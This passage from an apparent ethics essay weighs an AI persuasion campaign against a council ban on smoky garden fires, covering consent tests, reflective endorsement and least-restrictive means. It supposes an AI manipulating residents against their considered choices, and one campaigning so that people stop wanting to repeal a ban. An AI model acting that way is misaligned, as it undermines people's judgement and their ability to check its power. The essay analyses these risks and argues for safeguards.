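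To find out whether the AI's persuasion produced residents' consent, the council could ask two random groups whether they agree to the scheme, after only one group has talked to the AI. Suppose 35% of those who haven't talked to it agree, compared with 90% of those who have. Some of the gap may reflect honest learning, since people who have talked to the AI know what the conversations are like. But the council can't tell how much, so it should go by the answers of those who haven't. It should also end the scheme after a year unless residents renew their permission after a period without contact with the AI.

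All this becomes harder as people use AI in more of their lives. If a town's residents and councillors already ask the same system for advice every day, there may be no group that it hasn't influenced. Influence alone doesn't rule out consent, since friends and newspapers influence every vote. The problem is that one persuader with a stake in the answer might have been able to get the opposite answer just as easily.

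Even untainted consent from the 960 ordinary households wouldn't cover the 40 farmers.

### When a ban restricts people less

Suppose the council adopts most of these conditions. The AI announces its purpose, publishes its instructions, talks to each household once for 15 minutes at a human pace, and then stays silent for a month. A second adviser is available, and farmers can easily explain why they are carrying on. This campaign would be mild on every measure of restriction, but it might persuade only 500 households to stop, while an unrestricted AI could persuade 950.

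The least restrictive means rule then leads to a different result. If protecting the neighbours' health requires 850 households to stop, the campaign is not enough, and the council may consider a ban. It would be a mistake to rule out the ban by assuming that a campaign could be as mild as the restricted AI's and as successful as the unrestricted AI's.

Under Tarsney's standard, persuasion must never move anyone away from what she would endorse after reflection. In the trial, 60 households out of 100 endorsed stopping after reflection, so persuasion that meets the standard can get no more than about 600 of the 1,000 to stop. The other 400 include the farms, but also people who understand that their smoke harms the boy next door and don't care enough to stop. The council can justifiably stop those people for his sake. But to do so by persuasion, it would have to get them to act against their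 own considered choice, whereas a fine openly overrules that choice without altering it.

Such a ban still removes more options than a conversation does. It is the less restrictive choice only if we also count damage to people's judgement and their exposure to power that nobody can check, and only if the ban is limited. It should cover only garden fires, exempt the farms, and lapse after two years unless the council renews it. The AI shouldn't campaign for the ban or its renewal, because people's ability to repeal the ban offers little protection if the AI can stop them from wanting to.

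De Ridder and colleagues question the assumption that less restrictive policies are always preferable. They cite defenders of stricter rules who think such rules give people better opportunities to act on their own goals. They also worry that nudges can leave individuals responsible for things they can't control. This worry applies to a farmer whom an AI persuades to stop burning plastic in a district with no waste collection, when the council could instead send a lorry to collect it.

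### When doing nothing is better

If a farm's smoke reaches no neighbours and the farmer understands the risk to himself, stopping him may do little good. A leaflet would do no harm, but neither a ban nor a tireless persuader seems justified.

Waiting may also be right when the AI is the only source for the claim that the fumes are dangerous. A ban would rest on that claim as much as a conversation would, and the AI would have persuaded the councillors before they passed it. Until someone independent can check the research, the council risks overruling or misleading 1,000 households because of a mistake. But if the boy next door is already coughing, waiting also does harm. The council could then pass a short emergency ban while someone checks the research, since it can lift a ban in a month but may not know how to undo the effects of persuasion.

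An AI acting on its own initiative can't pass a ban. If nobody has authorised it to campaign and it can't show that people could resist a bad argument from it, it can still send the council the studies, along with reasons that others can check, and leave the householders alone.
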